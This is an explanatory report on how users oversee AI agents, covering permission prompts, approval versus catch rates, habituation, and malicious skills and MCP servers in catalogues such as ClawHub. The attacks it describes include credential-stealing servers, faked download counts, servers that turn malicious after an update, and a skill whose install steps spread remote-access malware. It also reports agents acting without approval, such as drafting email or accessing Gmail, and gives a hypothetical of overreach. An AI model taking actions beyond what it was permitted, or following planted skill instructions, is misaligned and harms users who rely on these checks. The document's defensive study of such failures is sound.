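# How users check the instructions, tools and actions of AI agents

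## What a user is asked to check, and when

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools, which are operations it can call, such as reading a file, running a command, opening a web page or sending a payment. Because an agent acts on real files and accounts, its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer. The companies that sell agents give users several chances to catch these mistakes. Users can choose the agent's tools, read the instructions it will follow, approve or refuse some of its actions, and review the finished work.

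A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer's safety case for an agent relies partly on users to stop whatever the other safeguards miss, it needs evidence of how often users do so.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer wants a coding agent to add a "download as PDF" button to a small company's invoicing website. Before typing the request, she installs a skill written by a stranger. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a kind of task, in this case producing PDFs. She also connects an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. This one lets the agent look up the company's bug reports. Then she opens the project, which contains a rules file, a text file that the agent reads as standing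 instructions. A colleague may have written it or copied it from another project. Before the agent has done any work, a bad line in any of these places could already steer everything it does next.

She can also limit the agent at this point with standing rules, which are settings that allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions in advance, such as "read anything in the project", "never delete" or "ask before using the network". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) calls this stage "a priori control", or control in advance. It is one of four forms of oversight found in interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers' habits differed a lot. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much". A third had little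 say because a different team had set up the agents.

The programmer now describes the button she wants, and the agent proposes a plan that lists the files it will change and the PDF library it will use. She reads the plan, objects to the library, and gets a second version. Developers in the interviews put serious effort into this joint planning, mostly to save reviewing later. They cut jobs into small pieces, and when the plan repeatedly failed to capture what was needed, one developer wrote the crucial code by hand and gave it to the agent. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out, since an agent may miss an unstated requirement that a human colleague would infer.

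Once the work starts, the user sees permission prompts, which are requests to approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. The action might be installing a library or running a script that came with the skill. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the user has to judge both what the operation would do and whether it fits the task she gave the agent. An action that goes beyond that task is called overreach, and it can happen even when every command is valid and the agent has permission to touch the files. For example, the agent might start deleting old invoices to tidy the database when nobody asked it to.

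Approval prompts interrupt users, who can turn them off with a bypass mode that lets the agent act without asking. An automatic reviewer is a middle option, in which a model judges each action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user.

A user can also monitor the agent during the run by following its log or written reasoning and stepping in when something looks wrong. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely did this. Most never looked at the reasoning, and some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an abnormally long run. The researchers suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not apply to an agent that works for hours. A permission prompt requires the user to check the agent at that moment, but the finding suggests that the user has quite possibly not been following the run.

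At the end, the programmer reviews the changed code and accepts it or sends it back. The interviewees talked about this final review more than any other form of oversight. How strict they were depended on the job. One approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another, who was building throwaway prototypes, was happy to let the agent "just run wild". Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code, and each round of fixes meant reading it all again. To save time, they checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But tests check only the cases they cover. For example, if the new PDF gets the tax wrong on discounted invoices and no test covers discounts, the tests will not catch the error. A fault that the available automatic checks do not reveal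 is called a silent defect.

The sample is heavily skewed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and nearly all used agents frequently at firms where cost hardly mattered. The interviews also record only what developers say they do. They can establish that developers check at four different moments, but not how many faults each check stops.

### How agents ask for permission

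The number and subject of the questions a programmer gets depend on the product. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposals for systems that let users set their own permissions with five commercial agents, which they tried out in late May and early June 2026. The agents were Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork desktop agent, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode and ChatGPT in agent mode.

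Twelve of the 21 proposals reduce the work users do to set permissions, for instance by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the request. Only three have the user make decisions while the agent runs. By contrast, four of the five commercial products relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. Where the products did not rely on frequent prompts, a model usually made the decision, with little for the user to see or adjust.

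A user's settings do not always show what she was asked to approve. The Claude chatbot let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking, and the log marked the action as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times across June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Creating a draft without approval is a minor matter, but a user with that setting would reasonably believe that she had been asked about every such action. In Claude Cowork, reopening an old session restored the folder access the user had granted earlier, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access inside the app.

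OpenAI's products varied just as much. Codex had an explicit switch for its automatic reviewer, which was off by default but covered every tool in the session at once. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that fell under a permission, and the user could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings and accessed Gmail without asking.

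Michael and Roesner studied a small sample, five products from two companies, and could only observe them from outside. Individual settings may well have changed since. The trade-off they describe is probably more durable, because it also appears in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user can answer many prompts herself, let an automatic reviewer answer them, or switch to bypass mode, where neither of them reviews the agent's actions.

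### Approval rate and catch rate

The easiest statistic to collect about permission prompts is the approval rate, which is the share of all prompts that users approve, whether or not the actions are harmless. People easily confuse it with the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or faulty items that the checker stops.

If 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and a user refuses 10 prompts and approves the other 990, her approval rate is 99% whether she refused all of the harmful prompts or none of them.

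In symbols, let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses by mistake. Then

approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*).

If 1% of prompts are harmful (*h* = 0.01), catching all of them instead of none lowers a user's approval rate by only one percentage point. The rate would fall just as much if the user were slightly more nervous and refused a few more harmless prompts.

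The approval rate limits how many harmful prompts a user can have caught. Someone who refuses only one of those 1,000 prompts cannot have caught more than one of the ten harmful ones. But in everyday use nobody knows how many prompts were harmful, so a high approval rate, such as Claude Code's, could come from attentive users or from users who press "yes" without reading. To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which items are bad, usually because they planted them.

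Browser makers faced this problem years ago. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how often people clicked through security warnings in Firefox and Chrome, based on over 25 million warnings shown in May and June 2013. People heeded most warnings about malicious software and fake login pages, clicking through between 9% and 23% of them, depending on the browser and the warning. Nearly all of those warnings were correct, so the clickthrough rate is close to a miss rate, the share of real threats that users ignored.

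The other kind of warning concerned a website's security certificate, the credential that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. People clicked through 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. These rates are much harder to interpret, because a certificate warning can mean an attack but often means that somebody misconfigured a server, and a person who clicks through may know that the alarm is false. Permission prompts are similar in that most of what a coding agent wants to do is harmless and users are right to approve it.

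Users in Akhawe and Felt's study heeded warnings much more often than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. Akhawe and Felt attribute the gap partly to older warning designs and partly to the laboratory setting. In one of the studies they review, over 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those logging in to their own accounts. Experiments on agents could similarly understate how careful people are if participants have nothing of their own at risk.

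### Why people stop looking

The closest precedent for the agent's permission prompt is the list of permissions that Android phones used to show before installing an app, and its record is worse than the browsers'. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the laboratory, the researchers could score the attention of 24 people. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed.

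Respondents also understood permissions poorly. Only 8 of 302 correctly answered all three of their questions about what a permission allowed, although the marking was strict and about half of the answers contained at least one correct choice. Some of the errors look like the designers' fault. For example, the permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. Felt and colleagues did not conclude that the list was useless. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

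Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. This may be habituation, the loss of attention to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, so the warning did little to distinguish one app from another. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people security warnings repeatedly in a brain scanner and saw activity in the visual areas drop sharply by the second showing. Such a fast drop is worrying when an agent may prompt its user dozens of times in an afternoon. Akhawe and Felt also found that people paid less attention to warnings where they were more frequent.

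Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, or to assume that all is well because the system has raised no alarm. It can affect even someone who is paying attention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. People without the aid were better at monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of automation bias among the developers they studied, mainly when the work was unfamiliar. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, having reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

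Harm is also rare, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first measured it in 2005 by having people search for objects in images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

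Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. Detection can fall much further for very rare items. Players of an airport-scanner game spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

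In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion), but their ability to tell a target from a non-target (their sensitivity) showed no reliable change. This suggests that tired eyes don't explain why people miss rare targets. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the criterion, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished and that the true shift is somewhat smaller.

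Whether permission prompts work the same way is unsettled. These experiments used images, and reading a command is a different task from scanning an X-ray. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and a user who approves a harmful action may not find out for weeks, if ever. If prompts do work the same way, a programmer could recognize a dangerous command in a quiz and still approve it as the two-hundredth prompt of the day.

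To get enough data in an hour, an experimenter studying agents has to plant harmful actions far more often than they occur in normal work, and that frequency may itself make participants more willing to refuse actions. Some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review deliberately used this effect. They gave people a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, which left them more willing to report targets in the long, dull stretch that followed. The catch rate in an experiment with frequent harmful actions could therefore be higher than in everyday use, even if every participant behaved naturally.

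## Choosing tools and skills from public catalogues

Users mostly find skills and MCP servers in public catalogues, which are websites that list thousands of them the way an app store lists apps. Researchers have scanned the contents of these catalogues many times, but there is little direct evidence of how people choose from them, mainly one small simulation and a couple of security demonstrations.

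### Twenty people and a mock catalogue

In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a mock catalogue of 13 MCP servers, with descriptions, source code and setup instructions. They asked 20 people to pick servers for an agent that plans trips. The participants did not know that four of the servers were malicious. One of the four offered weather information but also stole API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services.

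Fifteen of the 20 participants picked at least one malicious server, which is about what random choice would produce. Participants picked 3.15 servers on average, and a person who picked three of the 13 at random would get at least one malicious server 71% of the time. (The paper's introduction implies 12 servers instead of 13, which would make it 75%.) The comparison is rough, because participants wanted servers that would help a traveller, and the malicious ones may have looked unusually helpful. Still, there is no sign in the results or the participants' comments that they were screening for safety. One of them said, "I focus more on the functional implementation of these servers."

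Song and colleagues then told participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to find those four. The results table adds up to 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80, or 29%. One person found all four, two found three, four found two, five found one, and eight found none. Participants averaged 1.15 correct identifications, so here too they did about as well as guessing, since naming four servers at random would catch 1.23 malicious ones on average. Anyone who named fewer than four would have needed some skill to get the same score, but the table does not record how many harmless servers each person named.

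Participants' results varied widely around the average. The six who listed security among their roles found 13 of their 24 malicious servers, while the other fourteen found 10 of their 56. However, one of the six found none, as did the two participants with no experience in software or AI.

After the warning, 14 people searched the source code for file operations, outside communication and deliberately obscured passages. Others judged the server by its publisher, description or required configuration. Although these are sensible places to look, 19 of the 20 still had little confidence in their answers. In the interviews, at least 14 said star ratings, verified badges and similar signs of professionalism made them trust a server more and watch it less closely. Sixteen thought the catalogue's operator should be the gatekeeper.

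With only 20 participants, the 95% confidence interval for "15 out of 20" runs from about 51% to 91%. The researchers recruited through universities, research institutes and participants' referrals, so some participants may have shared habits. Participants also knew that the catalogue was a simulation, which may have made them careless in the first task. The second task probably errs in the other direction, because nearly a third of the servers were malicious and participants knew the exact number. Users of a real catalogue don't have that information, and malicious entries are usually much rarer. Since people often miss rare targets, 29% is more likely to be too high than too low for ordinary browsing.

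### A harmless skill with a false download count

In early 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, ran a test on ClawHub (then called ClawdHub), a catalogue of skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps, and it went by the names Clawdbot and Moltbot at the time. O'Reilly published a skill on ClawHub called "What Would Elon Do". According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill offered to help people think and make decisions like Elon Musk. O'Reilly gave it a false download count of more than 4,000, which took it to the top of the rankings.

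Paubox's *Moltbot AI assistant security flaws expose corporate data* reports that 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it within eight hours. When it ran, it displayed a message saying that it had harmlessly hacked the user, and it contacted O'Reilly's server only to prove that it had run. eDiscovery Today's *Cautionary Tale* (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that he had "deliberately excluded hostnames, file contents, credentials" and everything else he could have taken.

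His explanation, in an interview for The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, was that users "see a high download count and assume popularity equals safety". This is plausible and matches what Song and colleagues heard about star ratings, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Nobody knows how many people saw the listing without downloading the skill, so the 16 downloads cannot be turned into a rate. There was also no second copy of the skill with a genuine count, so the joke in the name or the position at the top of the page may explain some of the downloads. The test was more realistic than the mock catalogue, because these developers ran a stranger's skill on their own machines, with their own files at risk.

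Gizmodo's *Everyone Really Needs to Pump the Brakes on That Viral Moltbot* warned readers about O'Reilly's skill but repeated the false download count as fact, reporting that the skill had "racked up more than 4,000 downloads".

The security company Silverfort later ran a similar test. Its skill reached first place in its category and had about 3,900 executions in six days across more than 50 cities, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*. One user may account for many of those executions. Agents may also have chosen the skill without a person's involvement, since OpenClaw agents can search the catalogue themselves and downloads affect the ranking they see.

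A download count that nobody has inflated may still be some evidence that a skill is safe. The security company Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another catalogue, skills.sh, but found at least one in 13.4% of skills across ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) report these scans in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* and think community curation may explain the clean top 100. They nevertheless advise users not to treat popularity as a sign of safety, because publishers can inflate it and many malicious skills had significant download counts before they were removed. They also did not scan the rest of skills.sh, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of popularity from differences between the two catalogues.

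Even an installation count built up by real users can mislead if someone else has since taken over the skill. Some catalogues only link to skills that their authors keep on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over. They affected 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A new owner would have inherited the installation counts along with the skills.

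### What the listing shows and what the skill can do

Before installing a skill, a user can typically see its name, description, publisher, and stars or downloads. Several catalogues also show the result of an automatic scan. The user can often read the files too. The main instruction file is usually short. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of about 4,000 characters for ClawHub skills with a clean verdict, which takes three to four minutes to read. Scripts are harder to read, especially for someone who does not program. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of ClawHub skills, but Koc and colleagues later found code files in 10% of the skills in their dataset.

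A user cannot easily see how much authority she hands over when she installs a skill. Installing it means copying a folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. This gives the agent no new privileges, but the agent can then follow the skill's instructions with whatever access it already has, which may include the command line, her files, the network and her passwords.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined what skills could do in 6,309 listings from ClawHub and a second catalogue, skillsmp, in July and August 2026. Half of the listings contained evidence that the skill could run shell commands, which are commands typed directly to the operating system. There was also evidence that skills could read files (35% of listings), write files (31%), send data over the network (31%) and reach credentials (13%). Seven in ten listings showed evidence of at least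 one of these capabilities. Most of these skills are presumably not malicious, and many need the access to work.

A skill's author can list tools in the skill's file, and the list pre-approves those tools. In at least one major agent, it removes the permission prompts for them and leaves every other tool available. A user could easily mistake the list for a limit on what the skill can do, like a phone app's permissions. Of the 6,061 listings whose header the researchers could process, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Authors on ClawHub filled in the list about twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations were understated, compared with 31% on skillsmp. A user who read the declaration would therefore often think the skill was more limited than it was.

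A language model inferred these capabilities from each skill's files, so the figures describe what skills appear able to do, which may be more than they ever do. The researchers also left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody used, so the percentages do not describe either catalogue as a whole.

O'Reilly argues that even careful reading has lost much of its value, because a skill may look innocent as text and what matters is how the agent interprets it. "You can't audit runtime behaviour by reading static files," he told The Stack. Reading still helps, though, and O'Reilly seems to agree. He told 404 Media that people should not install the most popular skill without reading what it does, and that they should check who maintains it, when it last changed and which files it includes. Reading can reveal that a note-taking skill asks for the user's bank login, but not everything the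 agent will do when it applies an instruction to a real inbox.

### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates of the risk range from well under 1% to nearly half, so they don't much help a careful user decide how much to read. Three groups of researchers examined ClawHub at around the same time in early 2026 and reached different totals. Koi's *ClawHavoc* reports 341 malicious skills, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports 386, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76. The table compares the main estimates.

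| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early 2026 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub, to February 2026 | At least one critical security issue | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, around March 2026 | Flagged by the catalogue's own scanners | 46.8% |
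| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026 | Automated verdict "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | The same 67,453 | Automated verdict "malicious" | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on ClawHub and skillsmp, summer 2026 | Verdict of malicious intent from an automated scan | About 5% |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from what people count. A skill with a critical issue may be an attack, or it may download a file from an unfamiliar address for an innocent reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical issues in 534 skills and confirmed 76 as malicious. That is a minimum, because they did not have time to review every skill their detectors flagged.

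A single attacker can also account for most of the malicious skills in a catalogue. Of the 341 that Koi found, 335 appeared to come from one campaign. Without that campaign, the rate would have been 6 in 2,522, or about 0.2%. Any single percentage is therefore a poor forecast. Ten skills picked at random from the catalogue Koi audited had a 72% chance of including a malicious one, compared with about 3% for ten from the catalogue in Koc and colleagues' data a few months later. The later catalogue was more than twenty times as large, and by then its operator was blocking skills that its scanners flagged as malicious.

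Scanners also differ in how many skills they flag. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the catalogues' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They suspected false alarms, because scanners usually examine a skill by itself. A skill that reads cloud passwords, for example, looks alarming out of context, even though this behaviour is normal in a project for managing cloud servers. They therefore checked 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and its source GitHub repository to see whether the project explained the behaviour. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

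That 0.52% is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills. It is stronger evidence of false alarms than of safety, because an attacker can write a project description that matches a malicious skill, and skills that people upload directly to ClawHub may have no surrounding project to check. Still, this result makes it hard to believe that nearly half of ClawHub was malicious.

Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how common malicious skills are. A language model produced their verdicts, and they have not yet published human labels to compare with those verdicts.

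### Scanning since February 2026

ClawHub began scanning every published skill in early February 2026, after reports that hundreds of malicious ones were circulating undetected (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*). VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines, examines each skill, and a language model summarises what its code does. OpenClaw said it would automatically approve skills rated benign, keep suspicious ones available with a warning, and block downloads of malicious ones. The catalogue rescans each skill daily and shows the result on the skill's page.

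OpenClaw later worked with the chip company NVIDIA to add a Skill Card to every listing. The card shows who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what the scan found. ClawHub checks this information itself instead of copying the publisher's description, which is an improvement because Pandey and colleagues found authors' own declarations unreliable. The verdict now draws on three scanners. VirusTotal checks mainly for known malware, a second scanner checks for dangerous patterns in the code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive access.

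The three scanners rarely flag the same skills, although OpenClaw expected them to agree most of the time. In Koc and colleagues' data, at least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but in 82% of those cases only one did. All three flagged the same skill in 468 cases. The scanners look for different things, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean they work badly. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills with a malicious verdict and SkillSpector only 7%, while for suspicious skills the figures were 13% and 75%. Still, a user who sees a clean result from one scanner learns rather little about what another would find.

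Attackers can also get past scanners. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026.

For known malware, scanning should probably replace the user's reading. A scanner has already processed thousands of malicious files, and boredom does not affect its checks. It can also recheck a skill later, whereas a user who has read one version knows nothing about the next. Song and colleagues' participants did especially badly with threats that appear after an update, and only one of them correctly explained the server that was designed to behave well at first and turn malicious later.

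The suspicious verdict is harder to deal with because it leaves the decision to the user. Koc and colleagues describe it as a signal to review a skill before trusting it, and it applies to 25,504 skills, more than a third of the catalogue. One of them, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, is a remote control for Roku televisions. It does control the television, but it also accepts commands through a messaging channel that its description does not make clear. Whether that is acceptable depends on who can send those commands and whether the user wanted the feature, and a scanner cannot determine either.

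A skill that passes a security check may still do something a particular user doesn't want. A skill called Granola, which copies the user's meeting notes to her computer, got SkillSpector's highest risk score of 100 but a clean final verdict, and Koc and colleagues think both were right. The skill openly does what it offers to do, but it uses access that would be dangerous if misused. Over half of the skills that SkillSpector flagged for sending data elsewhere also received a clean verdict. Someone may want a skill to forward email summaries to her phone, for example, but a user who wants the summaries kept on her laptop would need to notice for herself that the skill sends them elsewhere.

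OpenClaw similarly warns users that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". But the available evidence gives little reason to expect users to catch what scans miss. Song and colleagues' participants caught 29% of the malicious servers after they had been explicitly warned and could see the code. Users could also ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of all listings, as most people ignored Android's permission list.

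None of these studies measured how people respond to the new labels. ClawHub could measure this fairly easily by recording how often visitors open a Skill Card before installing a skill, and how often they decide not to install one after seeing a "suspicious" warning. Hiding the download count from a random half of visitors would show how much it affects their choice.

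## Copying instructions and commands written by others

Much of what users give an agent is text that someone else wrote. They copy skills into their projects, fill rules files with lines from templates, and paste installation commands from web pages into a terminal, the window where users type commands to a computer. Public software projects keep a history of every change to their files, so researchers can measure how much of this text people change after copying it, but they can't tell from the history whether anyone read it.

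### Copied code before agents

Programmers copied code from strangers long before they had AI agents. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

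Acar, Backes and colleagues had already tested how the source of help affects developers' code in *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016). They gave 54 Android developers programming tasks that involved security or privacy. One group could look for help only on Stack Overflow, another only in the official documentation, another only in books, and the rest anywhere. The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the groups with documentation or books, but the documentation group produced significantly less working code than the Stack Overflow group. Only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened contained secure code.

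Running a copied snippet immediately shows a developer whether it works, but usually not whether it is secure. People who copy instructions for an agent have the same problem.

### Skills copied into projects

People can install a skill with a single terminal command (*@skills*, 2026), and most leave the text almost unchanged. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) compared 18,463 skills from the skills.sh catalogue with 23,199 skills inside ordinary GitHub projects, and matched 3,709 of the project skills to an original in the catalogue. They scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 by doubling the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both files and dividing by the files' combined length. Of the 2,462 matched skills that dealt with software engineering, 1,841 (75%) scored above 0.99, meaning they were almost identical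 to the originals.

About 53% of the copies also received no further changes after adoption, compared with 39% of the skills that had no match in the catalogue, most of which the projects had written themselves. The skill format was only about seven months old when the researchers stopped collecting data, so some copies had not had much time to change. The 75% is probably a little high too, because the matching relied on the skill's name and would miss a copy that somebody had renamed or thoroughly rewritten.

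Of the copies that never changed, 40% were out of date because the author had revised the original after the project adopted it. An unchanged copy misses the author's fixes, but it is also safe from a stranger who takes over the original and adds something harmful. This protection ends if the copied text includes an instruction to fetch a script from the web, since the script can still change.

Gao and colleagues also examined which parts people change, using a sample of 188 copies that differed from their originals. The most common edit was to the layout (49% of copies). People removed or added bundled files in 28% and adjusted firm rules for the agent's conduct in 16.5%. They changed the instructions for dealing with the user in only 1.6%. Those instructions matter for oversight because they often require the agent to get the user's consent before it acts. One project-management skill,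 for example, makes the agent ask before it merges code or deletes a branch. Users who copy a skill therefore tend to keep someone else's choices about which actions need their consent. About 12% of the skills in projects also contained a list of pre-approved tools.

Some of these developers may have left the consent rules unchanged because they read them and agreed with them. But if most people were reading skills closely and adapting them to their own tolerance for risk, more than 1.6% of the edited copies would probably show it.

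Licences and authors' names were the only content that adopters often deleted, so the next person to copy a skill may not be able to tell where it came from. According to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), skills circulate without version numbers or declared dependencies, and catalogues don't track which skills are copies of others. If somebody finds a dangerous line in a popular skill, there is no list of the projects that contain it.

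Edits meant to make a skill safer may not change much that a scanner can detect. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected the change histories of 84,200 skills and found 876 edits meant to improve security. They ran two security scanners on the skill before and after each edit. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the edits and more after 12.5%. Snyk's reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. For most edits, the count did not change. This is weak evidence that the edits failed, because scanners raise many false alarms and a new line such as "never print passwords" may help without removing anything a scanner counts. Still, an author's note saying "improved security" offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to copy the skill.

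### What people put in rules files

A rules file can do more damage than a skill, because the agent loads the whole file with every message instead of opening it only for a relevant task. Like skills, rules files contain a lot of copied text. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) examined the rules that 401 open-source projects had written for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and found that 28.7% of the lines were exact duplicates. A few projects account for a good part of this. In the projects that were not complete duplicates of another, an average of 16.3% of lines were duplicates, while the top ten exceeded 96%. Developers copied instructions about the model's behaviour more often than facts about their own project, as one would expect, because only the instructions make sense in other projects.

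The copied lines came from the documentation of software the project used, from similar projects, from public collections of templates, and from chatbots. One file still contained a chatbot's sentence beginning "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern". Jiang and Nam found such traces in only a small proportion of files, but people may have deleted them from others, so the count is a poor measure of how many rules a model wrote.

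Most rules concern ordinary programming. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorted the contents of 3,387 files in four formats. On average across the formats, 81% of files had a section of things to do or avoid and 71% explained how to build or install the software, while 30% had a section on security or handling passwords. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 Cursor files and classified about 4% of their content as security guidance or rules on who may access what. Much of that was too vague to check, such as "Security best practices are followed".

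Rules files can also contain bad advice that nobody intended as an attack. Sun and colleagues found one that described a secret key for signing login tokens and gave its default value as "banana". If someone copied that file into a real project and their agent used the default, logins could be easy to forge. Such problems were rare, at about 1.5% of the coded content.

Estimates of how often people revise rules files depend heavily on the sample. Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 files in Cursor's older format and found that 67.3% had never changed. Most belonged to small projects with one maintainer, many of them probably experiments that the owner had no reason to revisit. Shanto and colleagues had change records for 448 files and found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of them, but the records came only from code changes submitted by agents, so direct edits by developers would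 not appear. An unchanged file may also still be correct.

Colleagues have little chance to notice a rules file when it is added to a project. In Sun and colleagues' data, 60.7% of the changes that added a rules file involved more than ten files, and only 14.9% added the rules file alone. Most of the rules files (95.8%) had only one contributor from beginning to end.

People seem to revise rules mainly when the agent does something visibly wrong. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding another prohibition. This is a reasonable way to fix a known problem, but it would not uncover a copied rule that weakens security without causing errors the developer would notice.

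Old rules can also contradict newer ones. Projects that use several agents often keep a separate file of rules for each. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from such files and found that 16.1% would make two agents behave differently. In one location-tracking app, one agent was instructed to check the code's formatting with a program called Prettier and another to use Biome. This contradiction is harmless, but rules about which files an agent may delete could conflict in the same way.

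### Installation commands and invented packages

In March 2026 the security company Zscaler discovered a harmful skill for OpenClaw called "DeepSeek-Claw", whose name suggested a connection with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader* (Wani, 2026) describes the campaign. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, includes it among the notable attacks of May in its *Cyber Brief 26-06* (2026).

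A developer who found the skill saw a plausible name and installation steps, as with many legitimate skills. The steps installed malicious software, including Remcos, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Salivio (2026), in *Malicious OpenClaw skill spreads Remcos RAT & GhostLoader*, reports that an agent reading the file could carry out the steps automatically, so some victims may not have seen them. They might have typed only a request to set up the skill.

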